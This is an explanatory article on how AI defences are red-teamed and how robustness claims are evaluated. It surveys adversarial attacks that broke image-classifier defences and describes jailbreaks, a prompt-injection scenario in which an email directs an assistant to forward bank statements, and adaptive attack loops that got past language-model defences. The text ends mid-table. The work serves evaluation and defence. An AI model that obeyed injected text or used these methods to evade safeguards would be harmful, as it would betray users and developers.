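# Independent red-teaming of AI defences and the evaluation of robustness claims

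## What is claimed when an AI defence is called robust?

In AI security, a defence is any measure meant to keep an AI system behaving as its makers intended while somebody attacks it. It can be a way of training the model, a filter on the system's inputs or outputs, a standing instruction in its prompt, or a restriction in the software around it. Developers usually call these measures safeguards when they use them to prevent misuse of a commercial product. People who propose a defence nearly always publish a figure for how well it works. Red teams, groups that attack systems to find their weaknesses, then test the defence again. A red team is independent if its members did not design the defence and have nothing to gain from its success. In independent tests, the figure often drops, sometimes from near-perfect to near-useless.

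Robustness is closer to a relation between a system and a description of its attackers than to a property of the system alone. If that description changes, a system that counted as robust can count as broken, even though the system itself is the same.

### Three kinds of attack

An attack is an input designed to make a system do what its defence should prevent. The classic case concerns image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph by an amount too small to see, and GoogLeNet, a Google image network, changed its label. In the best-known version, the network labels the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, figures that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reproduces. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial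 example.

The method is short enough to state. During training, a network has a cost J, which measures how wrong its answer is. For each pixel the attacker computes whether making it brighter or darker would raise that cost, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

In the GoogLeNet demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. These small changes add up across the inputs, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If a unit in the network sums n inputs, with weights of average size m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn, and for a photograph n is many thousands.

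A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for instructions on making a weapon. After being refused, a user asks the chatbot to play a character in a novel who willingly explains the procedure in dialogue. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists such role-play among the common manual techniques, along with encoding the request in base64 or translating it into a language that the safety training barely covered.

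A reusable jailbreak is a much bigger problem than one bad answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) uses "universal jailbreak" to mean a technique that gets a user through a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model, with accurate information throughout. Evaluators differ on how broadly a technique must work to count as universal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats breadth as a matter of degree. Breadth is one of four axes in its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero on that axis.

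In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a line addressed to the assistant, telling it to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address, and the assistant does so. This can happen because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that NIST compares to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate the two attacks by whose intent suffers: a jailbreak goes against the intent of the model's designer, a prompt injection against that of its user. (NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user writes the overriding text, which overlaps with jailbreaking. The defences that Nasr and colleagues examined address the third-party kind.)

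### The threat model

A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker: what the attacker wants, knows, may change and may spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard it as part of the defence itself, since without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to. Typical entries for the three attacks look like this:

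| | Attack on an image classifier | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label, or one chosen label | An answer that the developer's rules forbid | An action that the user never asked for |
| Knowledge | Often the whole network | Often only the model's replies | Often only what the public product reveals |
| Permitted changes | Each pixel, by at most ε | Anything the user can type | Text in an email, web page or file that the model will read |
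| Budget | Computing time | Attempts, or hours of skilled work | Attempts, computing time, or hours of skilled work |

The attacker's goal determines which errors an evaluation should count. The maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and hardly at all about the reverse, so the evaluation should not count all errors together. The changes an attacker is permitted to make need not be small. An attacker who disguises malware can rewrite as much of it as he likes, provided it still does its damage. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) corrects the common belief that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition.

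Researchers who study image classifiers mostly settled on testing against small pixel changes because the rule is precise. Carlini and colleagues concede that this test is a poor match for real threats, but they argue that a system that fails it will almost certainly fail realistic tests too, although passing it proves little about how the system would do on them.

Researchers disagree, or at least ask different questions, about how an attacker's budget bears on robustness. GCG, a well-known automated attack on language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a string of 20 tokens, or word fragments. Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence robust just because breaking it takes this much effort. They argue that a defence lacks the kind of hardness cryptographers rely on if a cluster of rented processors can break it in 24 hours. They wanted to know whether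 a defence can be broken at all, regardless of effort. A company with a product on the market has good reason to care about the effort, and Davies accordingly reports how long jailbreaks take. Both measurements are legitimate, but a claim based on the second needs to state the attacker's budget, because a defence that survives ten hours of attack might still be broken in the eleventh.

An attack must also stay within a defence's threat model to count as a break. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain total size, and a critic defeats it with larger changes or with changes measured by a different rule, Carlini and colleagues count that as useful research but not as a break, because the claim didn't cover those changes.

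The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box to black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker has full access to the network's design, its parameters (the numbers set by training) and the gradients needed for the pixel attack above. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between grey-box, for instance when the attacker knows the design but not the parameters. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, because a system that returns a probability for every possible next word reveals far more than one that returns only finished text. A defence that survives a competent white-box attack should also survive attacks with weaker access, but surviving those does not show that it would survive a white-box attack.

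### One success against any number of failures

With a threat model in place the claim can be written down. Let f be a classifier, x an input with correct label y, and S(x) the set of all versions of x that the threat model permits, x itself included. The defence fails on x if

there is at least one x′ in S(x) with f(x′) ≠ y.

A robustness claim about a classifier f holds on an input x only if f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), where y is the correct label and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the claim covers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the claim holds. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for its public ranking of defended image classifiers.

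Robustness is hard to test because the claim covers every permitted x′. One successful x′ disproves it for that input, but failed attempts leave it open unless they cover every possibility, which is infeasible. Images in CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers each. The usual threat model lets each number move up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, which gives up to 17 values per number and about 10^3,780 permitted versions of one image. Some methods avoid listing them all, but Croce and colleagues note that calculating robustness exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice means that no known exact method scales to large ones.

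Random sampling is no substitute for adversarial testing, because attackers deliberately look for failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

The published figure is nearly always a bound on robust accuracy. If the best attack that the testers tried changes the label on 30% of inputs, robust accuracy is at most 70%, and it could be 10%. In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples, which cut its error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. This shows that robust accuracy against changes of that size was at most 82.1%, but it gives no lower bound, and a stronger attack could only reduce the figure. The top classifier in an early edition of the RobustBench ranking got 92.23% of unaltered pictures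 right and 66.58% under the standard set of attacks. Its designers had also tried another attack, which lowered the bound to 66.56%. Mathematical methods called certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but that bound tends to be far too pessimistic for networks not trained with certification in mind.

The same logic applies to language models, though the terms are less precise. A goal, such as obtaining a certain forbidden set of instructions, replaces the picture, and all the conversations that the threat model allows replace S(x). The defence fails on that goal if any of those conversations achieves it. Testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of goals achieved under a stated number of attempts and a stated scoring rule. Both are needed to interpret the rate. For example, an attack that has a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 63% chance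 of working at least once in a hundred tries. A low attack success rate can also overstate robustness, because it measures only what these attackers achieved, and a better team might achieve more. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more "time, resourcing, or luck" could do.

### Attackers who know the design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. This principle has since become a general rule in computer security. Carlini and colleagues apply it to AI, arguing that anyone evaluating a defence should assume the attacker knows how the defence works.

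A defence may still rely on a secret, but Carlini and colleagues ask that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By this standard, the parameters of a commercial language model are a questionable secret to rely on. A developer cannot replace them as easily as a password, and NIST cites work in which researchers recovered one layer of a production model through ordinary queries. Attacks tuned on a freely downloadable model also sometimes work on a closed one. Secrecy still increases the effort an attacker needs, which matters if the claim is about effort.

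Most disputes over robustness concern the difference between static and adaptive attacks, a distinction that follows from Kerckhoffs's principle. A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks that testers reuse without adjusting it to each defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. For example, developers of early chatbots added a line to the model's instructions that switched browsing off, and attackers learned to write a line that switched it back on. A list of attacks compiled before the developers added their line would not have included the attackers' response. Nasr and colleagues found that static lists were widely used to test defences for language models. When they adapted their attacks to twelve such defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

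A static test is useful because it takes little effort to run and repeat, and a defence that fails it is certainly broken. But Carlini and colleagues consider it of "very limited utility" as evidence that a defence works. The definition above supports this view, because a fixed list covers only a tiny part of S(x), and the defence's designers may well have had that part in mind.

### Who does the testing

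A defence's own author is almost always the first to test it. Academics come next, often working with researchers from AI companies. *The Attacker Moves Second* has fourteen authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who also ran an online competition with more than 500 entrants. Governments have set up institutes to do this testing, such as the one where Davies works. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), including Kenya, Japan, the European Union and the United States. Non-profits such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, examine models before release, and contractors do so for a fee. Anthropic also takes reports of suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks from outside researchers through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

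People call nearly all of these except the authors "independent", and they mean different things by it. The weakest sense is that the tester did not design the defence. Even this can blur: Nasr and colleagues credit Prompt Sandwiching, one of the twelve defences they broke, to Schulhoff, who is one of their own main contributors. (He evidently did not go easy on it.)

In a stricter sense, independence also depends on whether the company pays for the testing or invites the tester. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluation of the leading AI companies typically happens when the company opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and that the company controls the terms either way. Payment creates a conflict of interest, and even an unpaid invitation can come with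 limits on what the tester may report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects proposed remedies, including pooled funding, regulators who rotate assignments among auditors, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

That last proposal concerns freedom to publish, which is separate from the other two. SecureBio has published its own reports on models it assessed before launch, but it could assess them only because the developer gave it access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already arisen.

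Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that freedom to judge and publish is not enough if the evaluator cannot run the tests, repeat them and continue when the next model appears. They describe a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and its staff co-authored the report, but there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. By contrast, academics who run a downloadable model on their own computers can repeat tests as often as they like and publish without permission, but they cannot see the filters and monitoring that a company puts around its commercial products. An evaluator embedded in the company may see these safeguards but still need the company's consent to describe them.

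## Why did most published defences of image classifiers fail when outsiders tested them?

Image classifiers, which academics can test without a company's permission, have the longest record of independent testing. Four re-tests published between 2017 and 2024 covered 33 defences, all but one of them for images. The published claims held up for only two of the 33. In most of the other cases, the defence made adversarial examples harder to find with one search method but did not eliminate them, and its authors had tested it with that method or a similar one.

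### Ten detectors

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They had to reimplement seven of the detectors from the published descriptions because the code was unavailable, even on request. They tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew what kind of detector it was and how it was trained, but had to build a copy from different training data.

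The attack looks for the smallest change to a picture x that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where the first term measures the size of the change, ℓ falls as the network's score for the wrong label overtakes its other scores, and c sets the balance between the two. To defeat a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner rewrote ℓ to include it. One detector was a second network trained to tell altered pictures from natural ones, and it caught 98% of the altered digits made by the attacker who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier's scores F₁ to F_N with the detector's score D by adding one more label, "adversarial":

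score for "adversarial" = (D + 1) · (highest of F₁, …, F_N)

This score is the highest whenever D is above zero, which is when the detector would flag the input. An attack must therefore fool both the classifier and the detector to make the merged system choose an ordinary wrong label. The attack succeeded every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Some of the detectors relied on peculiarities of the test pictures. One used a statistical pattern that separated adversarial digits from natural ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the edges of the pictures, which are nearly always blank in MNIST but which the usual attacks altered. The pattern disappeared on the colour pictures of CIFAR-10. Another detector scored how typical a picture looked, but it rated the adversarial copy as more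 typical than the original 80% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The best of the ten detectors ran the network about 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged any picture on which the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures from the first attack written specifically for it. A tester who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. Carlini and Wagner worked out why the search had stalled, changed the attack's loss function ℓ to average over many random versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the pictures had to be about five times as large as against an undefended network, but they were still invisible. This was the only one of the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken.

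### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers need a gradient, the slope that tells the attacker which way to move each pixel. The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats the single step used against GoogLeNet, with a smaller step size α:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ)) )

After each step of the attack, the projection P returns any pixel changed by more than the permitted amount ε to that limit. If the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, the attack fails and the tester records a success for the defence. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence makes gradient-based attacks fail without removing the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens.

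A defence "shatters" gradients if it contains an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a classifier sees a single brightness value x between 0 and 1, and answers "day" if x is above 0.55 and "night" otherwise. Its cost on a daytime picture is J = 0.55 − x, which becomes positive once the answer is wrong. The slope of J is −1 everywhere. For a picture with x = 0.56 and a permitted change of 0.03, one step of the attack gives

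x′ = 0.56 + 0.03 · (−1) = 0.53

and the answer flips to "night". Now a defender adds a step g that rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. The picture at 0.56 becomes 0.6, and so does everything else between 0.55 and 0.65. Since g is flat there, the slope of 0.55 − g(x) is zero, and the same attack gives

x′ = 0.56 + 0.03 · 0 = 0.56

The attack has failed, and repeating it will not help, because the rounding has removed the slope. But 0.53 still rounds to 0.5, and the classifier still answers "night". The rounding has not changed the answer for any picture, except for ties at exactly 0.55.

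Athalye and colleagues get round this with a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which goes through the same operations in reverse. The attacker leaves the forward pass alone, rounding included, and in the backward pass puts a smooth function in place of the awkward one. Many defences only clean up the picture before an ordinary classifier f sees it, so that g(x) ≈ x. The simplest substitute for g is then x itself, whose slope is 1:

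∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

In the example, the attacker takes the slope of 0.55 − x at 0.6, gets −1, moves to 0.53 and succeeds. If the operation without a useful gradient is deeper in the network, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that resembles it. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps. The attacker must also use the substitute only in the backward pass, because using it in both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

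Gradients can also be random. Some defences alter the picture or the network by chance at every use, for instance by resizing the picture by a random amount, and a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation or EOT, is to attack the average. If t is a random alteration drawn from a set T, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

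The attacker averages the gradient over n random draws, takes one step and draws again. Athalye and colleagues found a usable direction with ten draws per step against one randomised defence at the 2018 conference.

Finally, gradients can vanish or explode, becoming too small or too large to guide the attack. This tends to happen when a defence cleans a picture by running it through a network repeatedly. The gradient through a chain of operations is a product of slopes, so if fifty operations in a row each halve it, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original reaches the pixels. BPDA lets the attacker skip the chain. The attacker can also search only among pictures that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, by writing x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and adjusting z.

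### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. The other nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and seven of them relied on gradient masking. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy that remained under the limits on pixel changes used in each re-test. The rows do not form a ranking because the test pictures differ. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is much the hardest of the three sets.

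| Defence | What it does | Masking | Test pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Writes each brightness as a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects pictures by their distance from their neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
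| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar generated one | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
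| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's adversarial examples | None | CIFAR-10, half the usual change | 15% |

The random resizing paper had considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack it tested left accuracy at 32.8%. EOT is roughly the attack it dismissed, and it reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a picture as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. PixelDefend had likewise set aside an attack on the whole system because the gradients would vanish. It reported 46% accuracy, and the re-test found 9%. Defense-GAN did better because its software implemented the defence imperfectly, and the imperfections interfered with the attack. The principle itself gave no protection, since Athalye and colleagues constructed pictures that a perfect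 version of the defence would have passed straight through to the classifier.

Gradient masking often leaves traces in a defence's own published results. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, should do at least as well as one with less access, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. If either result is reversed, the stronger attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search has missed. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training, had failed the first of these checks before the re-test, with a reported accuracy of 80% against a white-box attack but only 67% against examples made for another model. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 30%.

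### Adversarial training

The two survivors both trained the network on adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done in 2014 with a one-step attack. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead. Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters θ to make the average cost small. Their version makes the worst cost within the permitted change small:

minimise over θ: E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

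where δ is the change to the picture, and the limit applies to each pixel. For each batch of training pictures, PGD looks for the most damaging δ, and the training step then adjusts the network to label the altered pictures correctly. Nothing here interferes with the gradient. The attacks that Athalye and colleagues tried did find adversarial examples, but no more than the authors had said they would.

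"Survived" therefore means the published figure held up, although the network still got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong. Athalye and colleagues add that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when the attacker measures the size of a change differently.

Adding another defence to adversarial training often made networks less robust. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy under attack, but adding thermometer encoding reduced this to 30%. The inner maximisation in adversarial training needs an effective attack to generate training examples. If the added defence masks the gradient, the attack finds only weak examples, and the network learns to resist only those.

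### Thirteen defences whose authors had mostly tried

By 2020 the criticism had improved testing. The share of new defences that their authors tested with adaptive attacks rose from nearly none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from recent leading conferences to see whether the better testing had produced better defences. Twelve were for images and one was for speech recognition. Ten of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive test. All thirteen defences were weaker than claimed, and the re-test needed no new attack techniques.

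One defence appeared robust because the attacks in its original evaluation had not run for long enough. It trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the less likely labels, so that an attacker would struggle to fool all of them with one change. The original tests used many attack methods, several of them near-copies of PGD that took only ten steps. Reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues first made the steps three times larger, and accuracy fell to 26%. Fifty steps brought it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three tries per picture to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture that the defence mislabels and moves back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

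Another defence, which combined many yes-or-no networks using an error-correcting code, looked robust partly because of a numerical problem in its software. The program in effect computed an exponential and then took its logarithm. These operations cancel mathematically, but a computer's limited precision made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant operations and used a better loss function, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five tries each, brought it below 5%. The original paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each value by 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey, so an effective attack should have reduced accuracy to chance or below. The paper nevertheless took the fall in accuracy as the changes grew as evidence against gradient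 masking.

The third case is subtler, because the defence's developers "seemed to have done everything right", in the words of Tramèr and colleagues. An ordinary classifier proposed a label, and a detector trained for that label then accepted or rejected the picture. The developers tested this arrangement with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels. But only the detector for the proposed label matters, and the attack could use up its permitted changes on raising the "frog" detector's score while the classifier was answering "truck". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time and tried to make the classifier propose it and its detector accept it. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of harmless pictures. The accuracy of a second version of the defence, which used only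 the detectors, fell from 55% to 37%.

These three failures have little in common technically, and a checklist drawn up after the first would probably not have caught the third. But each mistake weakened the attack, and a weak attack can fail even against a weak defence. This is part of the reason such errors tend to make defences look stronger than they are.

Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they selected, but this result does not estimate how many published defences would fail. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and passed over ones they expected to fail for the same reason as one already on the list. They reported every defence they selected, whatever the result. They also wrote to all thirteen groups of authors beforehand, and twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

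Gradient masking also persisted. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, broke the gradient on purpose by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Its claimed accuracy under attack was 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient from 20,000 random points around the image and used it in an attack that reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

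### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Re-tests of this kind take weeks of expert work, and most new defences never get one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that even papers that tried to follow published testing guidelines could test their defences incorrectly. They blamed the lack of a test that didn't need adjusting for each new defence, so they built one, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if it survives all of them.

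Two of the four are improved versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the permitted change, check their progress at set points, and halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent moves have raised the cost or if progress has stopped. After each halving they resume from the best point so far. One version uses the ordinary cost, which has a known weakness. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, its labels stay the same, but its confidence in the top label becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published classifier whose gradient had vanished for almost every pixel value in this way, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better. The other version therefore uses a cost in which the scale cancels out:

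DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score for the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets particular wrong labels. Of the remaining two attacks, FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, while Square Attack uses no gradients and relies on up to 5,000 queries per picture.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it cut the figure by more than 10%. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four re-tests in this history, and Mądry, whose method had survived, co-wrote the one in 2020. AutoAttack came from a separate group and used a uniform procedure, so it adds independent evidence that published figures were usually too high.

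The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack as its common test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also lists the best-known accuracy for each model. A better attack can therefore lower a model's listed accuracy after publication.

### Why a standard suite is not enough

Tramèr and colleagues claimed in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone always has to study the particular defence and fit the attack to it. They supported this with the informal principle that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. They also had evidence from the automated tool AutoAttack, which had been tested on four of the thirteen defences they studied. It only partly succeeded against two of the four, while they broke both completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the others,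 such as those that detect and reject manipulated pictures.

Croce and Hein disagree with this less than they seem to, since they offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. The principle also doesn't fully support the claim. It shows that no fixed attack is enough, but leaves open whether a program could study a defence and devise a new attack for it, as recent work with AI agents has attempted. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* partly automated the process by having software choose and combine attacks, but those attacks came from AutoAttack.

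A 2024 defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and takes predictions from many of its layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescales these predictions and uses the third-highest score for each label, so that one or two fooled layers cannot decide the outcome. The defence had passed AutoAttack. When an attack altered a blank image to make the network answer "cat", the result also had cat-like features, which researchers associated with real robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its original code and attacked it in stages, using 100 test pictures each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred labels.

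| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and another cost | 11.3% | 13.8% |

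The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from removing CrossMax while searching for adversarial examples, which only a person or program that understood the defence would think to do. The rest of the attack uses techniques from 2018. A simple check could have exposed the problem earlier. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one built so that every picture has a known adversarial example nearby, then sees whether the attack finds it. The original paper's attack passed this check only 60% of the time.

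Outside testers make mistakes too. In the first version of the re-test, the attack ran in several stages and applied the limit on image changes to each stage separately. This let the total change grow to ten times the limit, which broke the threat model. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's authors, found the error. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, added a separate evaluation that another group had done at the same time, and published the figures above. The defence still failed against the corrected attack. The new version saves the altered images to disk and checks them with a second program that has no information about the attack.

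### Where RobustBench stands

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended models on RobustBench and classed them all as adversarially trained. The largest of the four groups, which differ in the pictures used and the changes permitted, has 98 models dating from 2018 to 2024. It uses CIFAR-10 and the usual limit of 8 steps in 255. The best model in this group labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% under attack for the leader in the early edition described above. The average for the group under AutoAttack is 53.44%. So after years of work on the most closely studied version of the problem, with tiny pictures, ten labels and changes too small to notice, the best model still mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under a standard attack. It labels more than half of those pictures correctly when they are unaltered.

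This robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The leading model scores 93.6%, about six points below the best undefended classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points for the CIFAR-10 group, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. Papers on robustness rarely report this comparison, so readers can't tell whether a defended model that scores 84% on unaltered pictures lost two points or ten because of the defence.

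## Have defences for language models held up better?

Defences for language models have mostly done worse than those for image classifiers. Research on image classifiers at least produced adversarial training, whose published figures held up when outsiders checked them. In three re-tests published from 2024 to 2026, testers got past all thirteen language-model defences they tried, each on a large share of their attempts. The re-test by Nasr and colleagues, by far the broadest, covered twelve of the thirteen.

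Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers now test defences for language models less well than they tested image defences ten years ago. Researchers who go beyond static lists of prompts usually run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. This is partly excusable, because no attack on text is as dependable as projected gradient descent is on images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but cannot move a word slightly towards another word, and changing one word can change the whole reply. Programs beat any human attacker on images, but skilled people still often beat them on text, although people cost more.

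### The attack loop

The re-test used existing kinds of attack, which Nasr and colleagues describe as versions of a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it brings the defended system to the forbidden behaviour, selects the most promising, and updates the method that generates candidates so that the next batch builds on them. Because each score comes from running the candidate through the defended system, the attack gradually adapts to that defence.

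In the gradient form, which includes GCG, the attacker uses the model's gradients to guess which tokens in a string to replace, tries a batch of replacements and keeps the best one. This requires white-box access. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for text and used it on only one of the twelve defences.

The reinforcement-learning form uses a second language model to write the attacks. In each session, this attacker model has five rounds in which to send a text, receive the reply and the score, and try again. After 32 sessions on a task, a training step adjusts the attacker's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. Nasr and colleagues used an attacker model without safety training and gave it the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

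In the search form, the attacker model stays unchanged and a program manages a pool of past attempts. The program groups the attempts by length and diversity so that near-copies of one good attempt do not fill the pool. It shows a few of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and asks for eight new versions. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a result of "failed" alone would give the search nothing to improve on. The search stops after 800 queries to the defended system.

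People do much the same when they read a refusal and rephrase the request.

### Twelve defences

Eight of the twelve defences were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, files and bookings while the attacker plants text in something the agent will read. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a set phrase, and an attack on Data Sentinel succeeded if the model did a different task from the one assigned. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

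| Defence | Class | Static or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
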